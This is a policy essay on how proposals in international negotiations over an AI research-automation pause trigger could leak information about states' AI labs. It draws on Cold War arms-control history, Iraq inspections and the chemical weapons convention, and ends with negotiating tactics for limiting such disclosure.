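Studying which inspections Iraq resisted would not have settled for American analysts whether it was hiding weapons. The Special Security Office was responsible for both guarding Iraq's leader and concealing its weapons programmes, so resistance at its sites would have been expected for either reason. Some intelligence analysts suggested at the time that Iraq was protecting its leader, but they did not persuade senior officials.

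The officials had reason to be suspicious. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had hidden how far its nuclear programme had progressed, and for years afterwards it concealed most of its biological weapons programme. Inspectors discovered the hidden work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. This history made every later refusal look worse and made it hard for any evidence to clear Iraq. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes were continuing, but they based this almost entirely on presumption. They had little direct evidence, and they expected little because Iraq was so good at concealment.

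Full access might have corrected the mistake. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists whom Coe and Vaynman cite, doubt this because inspectors cannot prove that a state is hiding nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have satisfied the United States, and that the Iraq Survey Group carried out such a search at modest cost after the invasion. But the group worked after Iraq's government had fallen, so it did not need the consent of a leader who feared for his life.

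Iraq's motive is still disputed. Some postwar investigations concluded that it resisted inspections because it wanted Iran or domestic enemies to believe it still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation. If they are wrong, the refusals were partly a bluff, and American officials believed what Iraq wanted others to believe. On either account, the refusals did not show what weapons Iraq had.

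Iraq is an imperfect comparison for trigger talks. It had lost a war and was resisting obligations imposed on it, while states discussing a trigger could leave the talks. Much of the evidence also came from inspections rather than negotiations over a new agreement.

### What the cases show together

Positions often reflected something real, but not always the capability in question. The MIRV offers reflected which side had tested MIRVs, and Japan's silence did conceal oversized ships. But the low-yield figures reflected how much more testing each state wanted, and Iraq's refusals probably reflected Saddam's fear of a coup. Even when a position correctly suggested a capability, it left out the most useful details, such as the speed of the Soviet programme and the size of the *Yamato*.

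Cases where a rival learned something new and true from a negotiating position alone are harder to find. The United States had a destroyer near the Soviet test, and the three naval powers had heard about Japan's ships before they asked about them, so in both cases the position added only a little to the evidence the rival already had. American officials had much less direct evidence about Iraq, so they relied more on its refusals and drew the wrong conclusion.

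Talks on an automation trigger could resemble Iraq more than the missile talks in this respect, because little is publicly known about most leading Chinese labs. American analysts would therefore be tempted to read more into a Chinese refusal, and they would have few ways to find out if they had misread it.

Four cases cannot show how often such inferences succeed, especially when writers pick them because the link between position and capability, or its absence, is easy to see. A less tidy example from the Vienna talks concerned missile defences. In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side should defend only its capital. The Soviet Union, which had almost finished a system of 64 launchers around Moscow, quickly agreed. Its acceptance fits the idea that states try to keep what they have, but the American proposal does not. The United States had no such defence around Washington,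 and its Safeguard programme was meant to protect missile sites. In 1972 Kissinger's office expected critics to call the Washington defence useless and say that nobody wanted it. A Soviet analyst who inferred American capabilities from the proposal would have been wrong.

The public record may also mislead in the other direction, by understating how often such inferences succeeded. An intelligence service that correctly inferred a secret from a rival's behaviour in talks would have every reason to keep quiet about it. Historians can study Vienna because archives have released the American memoranda, but the Soviet side is still known largely from what officials later told American negotiators.

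## How does a more precise definition give more away?

In the broad MIRV offers of 1970, each side named the activities it wanted to ban without having to describe its own missiles. A trigger for AI research automation would need far more detail, including what to measure, how to test it and what to leave out. A state would choose each detail with its own labs in mind.

Suppose state A always asks for a threshold 10 points above the level of its most automated lab, to leave some room, and rounds up to the next available figure. The lab is at 47 percent, so A wants 57. If the parties negotiate in single points, A asks for 57, and a rival that knows A's habit can work out the 47. If they negotiate in steps of five, A asks for 60, and the rival can place the lab only between 45 and 50. If the only choices are 25, 50 and 75, A asks for 75, and the lab could be anywhere from 40 to 65. No rival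 would know A's habit this well, but even one that doesn't know it may wonder why A asked for 57 rather than 60.

A precise figure reveals little if it comes from data that both sides already have. START, the strategic nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, defined a "heavy" missile as one with a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight (roughly, its payload) above 4,350 kilograms. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, both figures came from Soviet data on an existing missile, the SS-19, and the treaty's own documents listed that data.

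*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for AI. Its draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit it compares with public estimates for existing models, such as about 4 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A government could propose that limit without knowing anything private about its own labs, which is not true of most definitions of research automation.

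### Eight possible definitions

| What the trigger measures | What a state must know to propose a figure | What its preferred figure could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on automated research | How its labs divide chips between experiments that people run and experiments that AI runs | The supply of chips for research, and how far AI runs experiments |
| AI's share of new code | Counts from code records | Little at labs that publish the count; the rough level of automation at others |
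| Share of work that needs human direction | How often people step in, and where | Which decisions AI still gets wrong |
| Research speed-up | How fast the lab moved before and after it adopted AI, and what caused the change | Pace, and when it changed |
| Length of task that AI can complete | How the best internal model does on long tasks | The ability of unreleased models |
| Score on a named test | The scores of unreleased models | Those scores, and which tests the government runs |
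| Time needed to reach a dangerous capability | Level, pace and what is still missing | Pace, bottlenecks, and which capability the government fears |
| A verbal standard, such as "AI does most of the research" | Almost nothing | Little, until the parties argue about what it means |

An American delegation would reveal the least by discussing the share of code written by AI, since Google already publishes its figure. But that share is a poor guide to how fast research is moving. The amount of human direction is a better guide, though a state has to find out where people still step in before it can set a figure, and that comes close to identifying the lab's bottleneck. Research speed-up and time to a dangerous capability are closest to what governments worry about, but they also depend most on records and forecasts that labs keep private.

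### Research speed-up in detail

A trigger might require a pause at any lab moving at least twice as fast as it did in a base year. In this example, A's best lab moved 1.5 times as fast in 2025 as in 2024, and by 2026 it was moving 2.4 times as fast as in 2024. The lab must pause if the base year is 2024, but it can carry on if the base year is 2025, because its speed-up is then 2.4/1.5, or 1.6.

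A state far from the threshold, whose lab's speed went from 1 to 1.1 to 1.3, is below it with either base year and has little reason to care which is used. If A insists on 2025, its rival B therefore has some reason to think that A's lab is moving more than twice as fast as in 2024, and that much of the gain came by 2025. A could have protected its lab equally well by asking for a threshold of three times the 2024 speed. B would then have had a similar reason to think the lab was near the threshold, but no hint of when it sped up.

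The parties also have to decide which causes of acceleration count. A might propose to count only the acceleration caused by AI, leaving out the effect of extra chips and staff. A's lab now works at 2.4 times its 2024 speed, a gain of 1.4. If AI accounts for half of that gain, the lab's official speed-up falls to 1.7, below the trigger of 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent, the official speed-up is still 2.1. The proposal protects A's lab only if AI accounts for less than 1/1.4 of the gain, or about 71 percent. By pressing for it, A suggests that much of its progress comes from chips or hiring, which a rival that controls chip exports would like to know.

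Both requests could have innocent explanations. A's labs may not have kept usable records before 2025, and a trigger about automation arguably should leave out progress from buying more chips.

### Time to a dangerous capability in detail

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a target of this kind. Its limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Outsiders could estimate that time from Iran's stock of uranium and the number and type of its centrifuges, because the physics is well known. No such formula exists for AI, so a state's estimate would draw heavily on what its labs have told it.

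The trigger might require a pause once any lab is within 12 months of fully automating its research. B believes, from public sources, that A's best lab is 60 percent automated. A refuses 12 months but accepts six. If A's only aim is to avoid an immediate pause, it must estimate that the lab is between six and 12 months from full automation. The lab has 40 percentage points left, so A must expect it to gain between 3.3 and 6.7 points a month. B has learned roughly how fast A expects the lab to progress. A dispute over a 70 percent threshold would have revealed this less directly.

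Progress is unlikely to be this even, because the last tasks may be the hardest. The two delegations would then have to discuss why those tasks are hard. They would also have to agree on how many chips the estimate assumes. If A's experts argue that a shortage of chips will add a year, they have identified chips as a bottleneck.

### Telemetry in the missile talks

American negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. During a flight test, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel flow to the ground on dozens of channels. The United States intercepted this telemetry to learn about Soviet missiles and check that they complied with arms agreements. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting some channels. If American negotiators had listed the channels that had to stay readable, Moscow would have learned which ones the United States could receive and needed.

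According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), three administrations forbade American negotiators to mention telemetry, even while they pressed for limits on deliberate concealment. The two sides discussed it only after a Soviet negotiator brought it up. The 1972 agreements had also avoided naming spy satellites, using instead the phrase "national technical means", a euphemism discussed in The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*.

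SALT II, signed in 1979, banned encryption that impeded verification of the treaty but did not specify which data verification required. During the negotiations, the New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) reported that some American officials thought this vagueness would let Moscow keep hiding important information about new missiles.

The United States tried to narrow the clause with examples. In December 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that encryption like that used in a test on 29 July would impede verification. Vance wrote that Gromyko did not contradict him (*Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, 1978). The United States later cited a test of 21 December too. An example gives away less than a list, because it shows that the encryption hid something important without showing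 what. It also binds the other side less, since Gromyko had not agreed to it.

The clause had another weakness, which a general on the American delegation called a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. The Soviet Union promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, then blocked the provisions the Americans wanted in the treaty.

Which telemetry channels stayed readable mattered a great deal. An American official told a magazine (Robinson, 1979, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*) that without data on fuel flow it would be hard to work out a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight. Soviet negotiators also wanted to encrypt data on accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The official was not very worried about this and told the magazine why: the United States had a secret way to measure accuracy without telemetry. If American negotiators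 had given up the accuracy channels too easily, Moscow might have guessed that this method existed.

Another unnamed American expert told Robinson that the Soviet Union was developing a capsule that would record the data on board and parachute it to earth, leaving nothing to intercept. The expert said the work began once Moscow discovered how much the United States depended on telemetry. This is one person's account, and it does not show that Moscow learned of that dependence from the talks. Still, the capsule illustrates what a rival can do once it knows which data the other side relies on.

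Colleagues in the same government may be the first to learn a secret from a precise clause. In 1982 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked for a list of the telemetry parameters that American intelligence had and needed, and for an assessment of the harm if the Soviet Union saw it. An officer on the CIA's arms control staff objected in *Access to Telemetry* (1982), warning that circulating such details among policymakers would lead to "more compromises about our telemetry capabilities". The officer also resented other agencies voting on intelligence matters, so the objection was partly about who controlled those decisions. But a ministry drafting a precise automation trigger would face the same difficulty, because the draft would pass through many offices, and each would want to know where the figure in it came from.

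The START negotiators had to decide how strongly missiles must transmit telemetry, and one option was a minimum power of one watt. The head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, argued against this in *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (1990) and recommended that both sides keep to "current practices". In November 1990 the White House's national security staff asked which signal parameters the intelligence agencies would want if the treaty had to name them. The office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) repeated the advice to keep to current practices and gave specific parameters as a fallback.

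The agency justified "current practices" by the quality and cost of collecting the signals. The declassified text doesn't list secrecy as a reason, but the wording would have kept Soviet signals readable without revealing to Moscow which features of them mattered. The agency had chosen its fallback parameters to give analysts the error rates they wanted on most tests, so Soviet engineers could have used those parameters to estimate how weak a signal American satellites could read. When the government released the memo in 2019, it appears to have blacked out the parameters.

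The same memo described the data the United States was collecting as "adequate but not robust". A demand for stronger signals would have let Moscow guess this too, because asking for more shows that a state finds its current view of its rival insufficient.

The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990) reproduces a paper based on this advice, which the United States gave Soviet negotiators in December. The paper proposed that both sidesongoing transmit telemetry as they had on 1 December 1990 for another five years, and exchange tapes of it after each test. The final treaty prohibited any practice that denied full access to telemetry, with limited exceptions, according to an official summary in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. Full access meant that neither side had to say which channels it cared about, but each had to hand over data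 from its own missiles. Under New START, the treaty that followed in 2010, the side that launches a missile specifies the frequencies and modulation, according to a treaty text on the U.S. Department of Defense website, so the side that receives the data does not have to reveal what it could have intercepted.

If a delegation in trigger talks insists that foreign labs log every experiment that AI chose, its rival could learn which records the delegation's analysts rely on to measure automation.

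### Exemptions and test procedures

A state can want a high threshold for many reasons, but an exemption describes a particular kind of work or event that the state wants to protect. The American telemetry proposal let each side withhold part of the data from a flight if an anomaly raised serious security concerns. Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, circulated the reasoning in *Data Denial in START*. The exemption was for serious, unexpected faults and their remedies, and neither side was to use it to hide new developments.

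Under the proposal, a side could have withheld data on only a few flights a year, and would have had to explain why. Whenever it did, the other side would therefore have learned that something had gone badly wrong in that test. A safety exemption in an automation trigger could reveal incidents in the same way. If A may leave a project out of the count after a dangerous incident, B learns of an incident whenever A does so.

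The scope of a clause can also endanger secrets unrelated to its subject. In early 1990 American officials considered applying the telemetry rules to the upper stages of missiles, not just the first. The National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, planned to use motors of the same type as one of these upper stages to lift satellites into higher orbits. In its *Data Denial Agreement* (1990), the agency warned that the change could widen inspections at suspect sites, where inspectors were to look only for first stages. Upper stages are much smaller, so inspectors looking for them could have searched smaller spaces and come closer to spy satellites. The agency suggested that it might be better not to mention upper stages in the text at all. An explicit exemption would have given Moscow a reason to ask what they were for.

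Asking for an exemption can give away more than asking for a higher threshold. Suppose the trigger takes effect when AI-run experiments use 30 percent of a lab's research computing power. At A's lab they use 40 percent, with 25 points in small runs on fewer than 64 chips and 15 points in larger ones. A could ask for a threshold of 50 percent, which would suggest that its lab is near the trigger. Or it could ask to exclude small runs, which would bring the lab's count down to 15 percent. The second request would also suggest that A's AI does much of its work in small, quick experiments, which is a clue to the lab's methods.

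A far state might want the same exemption because small runs are hard to track. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models needed less computing power than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. B should therefore be cautious about what it infers from A's request, but should also notice that the exemption would leave out much important research.

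Test procedures raise the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent of a set of research tasks, and A's unreleased model solves 35 percent in an hour and 70 percent in a day. A would want a one-hour limit to stay below the threshold. A state whose model scores 10 and 15 percent would accept either limit. If A argues hard for the shorter test, B may infer that A's model gains a lot from extra time, even though neither side has mentioned a score. A could also want the shorter test because day-long tests use more computing power and so cost more.

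### Novichok agents and the chemical weapons list

In the telemetry talks, precise wording could have exposed how the United States collected its information. Western governments had a similar worry about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention prohibits any toxic chemical as a weapon, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion, but its routine declarations and inspections depend heavily on lists of particular chemicals. Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, did not appear on those lists until 2020.

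The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that Western governments already knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to list them. A proposal to list specific compounds could have exposed how much Western intelligence knew and how it had found out. It could also have helped other states or terrorists make the agents. Russia, which inherited the Soviet programme, had its own reasons not to raise the subject.

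By then Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, had publicly described some Novichoks. But Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the subject reached the agenda of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, only after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Someone had poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter. Britain told the OPCW that Russia had for years failed to declare chemical weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations.

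After the attack, states had much less to gain from staying silent about the chemical. Investigators had samples, and OPCW laboratories confirmed that the chemical matched the one Britain had identified. Britain could therefore discuss the chemical's structure without pointing to a source inside Russia. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding two families of chemicals to the list.

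Russia first objected, but changed its position after other states accepted its alternative proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Part of that proposal covered a narrower set of chemicals from the same two families. The proposal also included another compound that Mirzayanov had described and two families of carbamates, a different class of chemicals. The United States had studied these carbamates as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized them.

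A proposal can therefore reveal what a state knows about its rival as well as what it has itself. By naming the carbamates, Russia drew attention to old American research. This didn't necessarily reveal any Russian intelligence, because the research may already have been public. Similarly, any government could cite Mirzayanov's public account for some of the Novichoks.

The member states adopted the additions in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The lists cover whole families of chemicals, so they include the agent used in Salisbury without singling it out, and official OPCW documents do not call the chemicals Novichoks. The parties therefore did not have to agree on who had made the agent in order to control it.

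Precise wording became easier once the facts were public, which suggests that the United States would reveal less than China by defining an automation trigger precisely. American negotiators could cite published figures for several measures. Chinese negotiators have fewer to cite, so a precise proposal from Beijing would look more as if it were based on inside knowledge.

### The price of vagueness

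SALT II's vague encryption clause led to a long dispute. The Soviet Union reportedly began encrypting much more telemetry around 1981. The Reagan administration called this a violation, but Moscow said it was complying with the treaty. The Washington Post reported that American officials conceded that deciding when encryption was extensive enough to impede verification was a "judgment call." In 1986 Reagan cited continuing Soviet noncompliance when he announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's limits.

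The wording was not the only reason the Soviet Union encrypted more. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American SALT II delegation, thought that encryption had increased once Washington made clear that it would not ratify the treaty.

An exact number did not prevent disputes either. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from an existing missile's. Moscow had already declared one new type when it began testing the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13. The United States estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. The Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25.

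The Soviet Union would not disclose either missile's specifications, so the two sides could not settle the matter. When Soviet negotiators suggested the same 5 percent rule for START in 1990, the U.S. Department of State told the American delegation to leave throw-weight out of the rule because it feared similar ambiguities. A speed-up trigger would have the same flaw, because "twice as fast" is only as clear as the base-year figure, which perhaps only the lab's own government knows. The parties would have to disclose the baseline to make the precise threshold useful.

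Vague wording also makes cheating easier. Suppose AI replaces just over half of the staff hours at a lab but makes few of the research decisions. If the trigger takes effect when AI does "most of the research", the lab's government can deny that this has happened by pointing out that people make most of the decisions, even if a rival correctly objects that AI does most of the work. The government can keep the lab running while they argue, and it may not think of this as cheating.

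To settle the argument, one side probably has to reveal what the vague wording let it keep secret. The accused state can clear itself by showing its records. The accuser can support its charge by explaining how it knows, which American negotiators tried to avoid doing in the case of telemetry. Either disclosure may come during a crisis, when the rival has the most reason to use it.

Delaying disclosure can still be worthwhile for a lab's level of automation, because that figure soon goes out of date. Delay helps less with a method or a bottleneck, which stays useful to a rival for longer. Vague wording therefore protects figures better than it protects the details that exemptions and test procedures expose.

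### Why AI measures wear out

Even a precise definition that both sides like may not last. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 about AI thresholds in general. Participants largely agreed that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and that weak evaluations make it hard to tell what a model can do. They disagreed about thresholds based on training compute. Some liked that outsiders could verify them, while others thought that such thresholds could quickly become ineffective and that companies could game them.

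The survey also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. If a trigger is based on AI's share of new code, a lab near the threshold could lower its recorded share without changing its research by having engineers lightly edit what AI writes and record it as their own.

Compute limits become less effective over time because developers learn to do more with the same number of calculations. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ calculations proposed by Scher and colleagues could achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁴, twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. They expect models trained at the limit to improve as efficiency increases, and the draft agreement allows the parties to change the limit after the agreement takes effect.

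Automation measures can also reach the top of their scale. Google's share of AI-generated code rose from 25 to 50 percent in about a year, so a 50 percent threshold could have been out of date before two governments finished negotiating it. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

Small differences in automation matter more near the top of the scale. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest, a lab that was 50 percent automated would move at twice its old speed, and one that was 55 percent automated would move at 2.2 times. At 90 percent it would move 10 times as fast, and at 95 percent, 20 times. Real labs would gain less, but the pattern would be similar. Negotiators who began with steps of 10 points might therefore need steps of one point later, so their positions would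 reveal more just as the labs became more sensitive.

Each revision also gives B another position to compare with the last. If A asked for a threshold of 60 percent in the first talks and asks for 75 a year later, B can estimate that A's lab has gained about 15 points in that year. B can make this estimate without knowing the lab's actual level, as long as A leaves the same margin above it both times.

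A request to revise the test may also reveal something about a state's capabilities. When a model nears a perfect score on the agreed test, its developer usually finds out first. If A suddenly proposes a harder test, B may suspect that one of A's unreleased models scores nearly perfectly on the current one. A could wait for B to ask, but until then the trigger would depend on a test that no longer separates strong models from stronger ones.

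The chemical weapons lists stayed the same for 23 years, and the American telemetry proposal of 1990 would have fixed transmission practices for five years, but an automation trigger might need new terms every year. By the second round, B would have the first year's reports to compare with A's first request. If A had asked for 60 percent and then reported its lab at 50, B would know roughly how much margin A wanted and could interpret A's next request far more accurately.

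## Which negotiating tactics limit what the talks reveal?

A government that has to propose new terms every year needs to do so without revealing its labs' capabilities. The economist Roger Myerson studied a general version of this problem in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (1983). A "principal" designs the terms and knows something the other parties don't. To hide the secret, the principal must propose the same terms whatever the secret is, but the secret may affect which terms the principal prefers. The principal can resolve this by proposing the same arrangement in every case, leaving the choice of terms open until the arrangement is in force.

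### The same proposal from near and far states

Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, use the example of a worker who proposes a contract and knows better than the employer how productive she is. She produces either 1 or 2, and demanding work bothers her half as much if she produces 2. She can offer the employer a choice of two jobs for her to pick from later, an easy one that pays 1 and one that pays 2 but is just hard enough that a less productive worker would gain nothing by taking it. Both kinds of worker can make this offer, so the employer learns nothing from it and finds out which kind it has hired only when she picks a job. In their framework, whatever the worker could achieve by making different offers depending on her productivity, she could also achieve by always making the same one.

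In talks about a trigger, State A could similarly propose a treaty that lets it choose, 30 days after signing, between a 50 percent threshold with light inspections and a 75 percent threshold with heavy ones. A state close to automating AI research would choose 75 percent and a state far from it would choose 50, but both could propose the same treaty. State B would still learn which kind of state A is, but only after B had taken on its own obligations and the treaty had limited what inspectors may see. A ministry with no figures for its labs could use the 30 days to collect some.

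B has to want the treaty before it knows what A will choose. Suppose B gains 2 if A is far and loses 1 if A is near. If B puts the chance that A is near at 0.40, its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so it signs. It refuses if it puts that chance above two-thirds.

In the theoretical model, the principal makes an offer that the others can only accept or reject. Real delegations exchange counter-offers, and each reply A makes can reveal some of its private information. B also has private information. *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (2019) notes that only a few studies have examined which terms an informed party would choose in a trade between two sides.

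The theory also assumes that agreed terms hold, but governments can withdraw from treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting a state leave such an agreement on four months' notice. Under that rule, B could sign, see A choose 75 percent, and be out of the treaty four months later.

A proposer who hides its secret may also get worse terms than it could have had. Mylovanov and Tröger showed in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* that the proposer need not lose anything by hiding it if each side's secret affects only its own gains and the parties can compensate each other in something like money. A's level of automation does not meet the first condition, because it directly affects B's gains too. Governments also have only rough substitutes for money, such as chip licences and tariff cuts.

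B may not want A to hide everything. *How Informed Do You Want Your Principal to Be?* finds that barring sellers from using any private information could leave buyers worse off, because some of that information makes extra trades possible. Similarly, a delegation that ignored everything it knew about its labs might propose a test that none of them could run.

### Nixon's menu, and what happens when both sides wait

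American officials had analysed five possible arrangements with the Soviet Union before Nixon sent Gerard Smith his instructions in July 1969. In *Letter From President Nixon*, Nixon declined to propose any of them but let Smith outline three. Smith could offer to examine these and any Soviet ideas, and explain that the United States wished "to hear their views before advancing any additional ones ourselves". Nixon might release parts of a fourth once a panel had finished studying multiple-warhead missiles, or MIRVs.

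Nixon wrote that he could not choose among the arrangements without some sign of what Moscow wanted, so he was partly undecided, not just hiding a preference. According to Kieninger, he also saw little point in offering a serious opening position that the Soviets might answer with propaganda. Smith wanted to start with a comprehensive proposal and fall back on narrower ones if necessary.

Offering a menu of possible thresholds lets a state see which ones interest its rival without committing to any of them. But the rival can treat every item as a concession already made, and it can notice what is missing. If state A's menu includes thresholds for coding and staff hours but none for research decisions, state B will wonder why A left those out.

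The Soviet Union was also waiting to hear from the other side. When the talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the two sides tossed a coin to decide who would speak first. The Soviets won, proposed nothing startling and seemed eager for the Americans to take their turn, according to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* (1969). The Americans described their forces in detail, but the State Department's *Strategic Considerations* (1969) also told the delegation to find out as much as possible about Soviet strategic planning.

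By the following spring the United States had presented two approaches, but neither side understood the other well. The chief Soviet delegate said his side was still uncertain about American intentions. Smith wrote in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* that this might be true and added, "That goes for us, too."

A simple game shows how mutual caution can stall talks. An agreement is worth 3 to each side and requires at least one side to reveal its position, which loses that side 1. Each side would like the other to go first, but would rather go first than get no agreement. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each side waits one time in three, so both wait one time in nine. If the loss from revealing a position rises to 2, each side waits two times in three, and both wait four times in nine. Talks on an automation trigger could therefore stall more easily when each position reveals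 more about a state's capabilities.

### Settling the structure before the numbers

Nixon and Kissinger broke the impasse over missiles through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971, Kissinger offered to accept an agreement on missile defences if the Soviet Union committed to further work on limiting offensive weapons. Neither side would start building new launchers for intercontinental missiles until they had formally agreed on offensive weapons, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. This settled how the parts of a deal would fit together without requiring either side to name a preferred total.

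The structure still affected the totals. A freeze favours the side with more launchers, and the 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. Critics accused Nixon of surrendering American superiority. A state that agrees to a structure first may also give up much of its say over the numbers.

For an automation trigger, the parties could first agree on who measures, how often, and what a state must do once the trigger is met, and leave the threshold until last. This would hide how far a lab has automated its research for longer than it would hide the lab's methods, because a state can reveal those methods by arguing over what to measure. The last stage could also be harder, since only the threshold, a sensitive figure, would be left to negotiate.

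Finke suggests leaving some decisions until after signing. In his scenario, governments limit the computing power used to train AI for a fixed period, then a new organisation sets the conditions for relaxing the limit. The governments would not have to reveal which conditions their own labs could meet soonest, though they would still need to agree on the initial limit. Finke also warns that governments may be less willing to sign if they might later disagree with an expert council that has power over the limit.

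### Borrowing figures and text

A delegation can also propose a number that someone else has published. AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies, and independent scientists could recommend others. If only one published figure exists and every state would propose it, the proposal reveals nothing. With three figures to choose from, A's choice can convey at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), compared with up to 6.7 bits for a free choice among the whole percentages from 0 to 100.

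No government is known to have used this tactic for an automation trigger, so the case for it is theoretical. A company may have set its threshold with its own models in mind, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that an American company's threshold favors American labs. A threshold from independent scientists would draw less suspicion, but they would have to rely on public data and might choose one that a state has already passed.

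Negotiators could also borrow whole clauses, such as those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would each keep their own means of checking compliance. Neither delegation would have to write the first draft, because both could mark up this text. Each deletion would still be a kind of refusal, and B would notice if A crossed out only the clauses on research.

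Finke considers having an expert council judge progress on a published list of open safety problems, much as mathematicians do with the Millennium Prize Problems. Such a condition depends less on any state's current AI capabilities. It is meant for relaxing limits, but a trigger could use similar milestones. Governments would then argue about the science rather than about their labs, although a lab close to solving one of the problems would still have something to hide.

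### Unofficial talks and small exchanges

In unofficial talks, retired officials and academics can propose a threshold that neither government has endorsed, and both governments can disown it if the discussion goes badly. The main drawback is that nothing said in these talks binds anyone, so the official delegations may have to repeat the argument. Unofficial talks can also reveal more than official ones if they include lab researchers, who know more than diplomats do. B will ask who paid for A's experts to attend and whom they will brief when they get home.

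Some Americans openly value talks for what they reveal. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue shows where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it has succeeded or failed. Chu warned that without dialogue the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to be careful in any conversation about AI, official or not.

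Kyle Chan has suggested starting with limited exchanges of harmless technical information, EconoTimes reported. This would reduce the drawbacks of being cautious about what to reveal. The two sides could use invented data to compare how they define an experiment or count staff hours. They would find out whether they can work together before either had to mention a real lab.

New START is a partial precedent. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research group, writes that the treaty did not need missile telemetry for verification, but the US Senate wanted to keep exchanging it to build confidence. The parties limited the number of exchanges, which also limited what the United States could do with the data. Small exchanges can therefore be safe, but they postpone the hardest question, which is where to set the threshold. A state can also reveal something about its capabilities by what it refuses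 to exchange.

### Sealed positions and fixed replies

If each side is waiting for the other to go first, they can write down their preferred thresholds and exchange them at the same moment. Neither could then adjust its figure after seeing the other's. In the game above, neither could gain by waiting, and both would reveal their positions as long as the agreement was worth more than the exposure.

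Submitting opening figures simultaneously makes the exposure more equal but doesn't reduce it. Each side still learns what the other wants, unless the figures are compared under encryption or by a neutral body that keeps them secret. Each figure may also reveal more than an ordinary opening offer, because neither side could copy or counter the other's. If one side proposes a trigger of 40 percent and the other 80, both have revealed their positions and may be no closer to a deal.

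A fixed reply hides much more. According to Kieninger, American negotiators in 1968 had orders to refer to Washington any specific Soviet proposal to halt MIRV testing or deployment. The instruction would have produced the same first answer whatever the United States thought of the proposal. In December 1972 the Soviets raised the issue of American weapons stationed in Europe and Asia. A memorandum in Nixon's National Security Council files, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, recommended that the delegation state its disagreement without giving a detailed rebuttal, and Kissinger approved the recommendation.

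The National Security Council's *Instructions for SALT, Geneva, September 24, 1973* (1973) told negotiators to seek a Soviet reaction to proposals from May. Nixon would review the American position only after the Soviets had responded. If the Soviet Union had followed the same rule, neither side could have changed its position.

A delegation could follow a fixed routine for some answers and respond normally to the rest. In the earlier example, near states refuse a 60 percent threshold eight times in ten and far states four times in ten, and a refusal raises B's estimate that A is near from 0.61 to 0.76. If A secretly flips a coin before each answer, refusing automatically on heads and answering normally on tails, near states would refuse nine times in ten and far states seven times in ten. A refusal would then raise B's estimate only to 0.67.

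But this also halves the chance that A accepts, from 20 to 10 percent for a near state and from 60 to 30 percent for a far one. When A accepts, B learns as much as it would have without the coin. A delegation that refused everything would reveal nothing through its answers but never reach an agreement.

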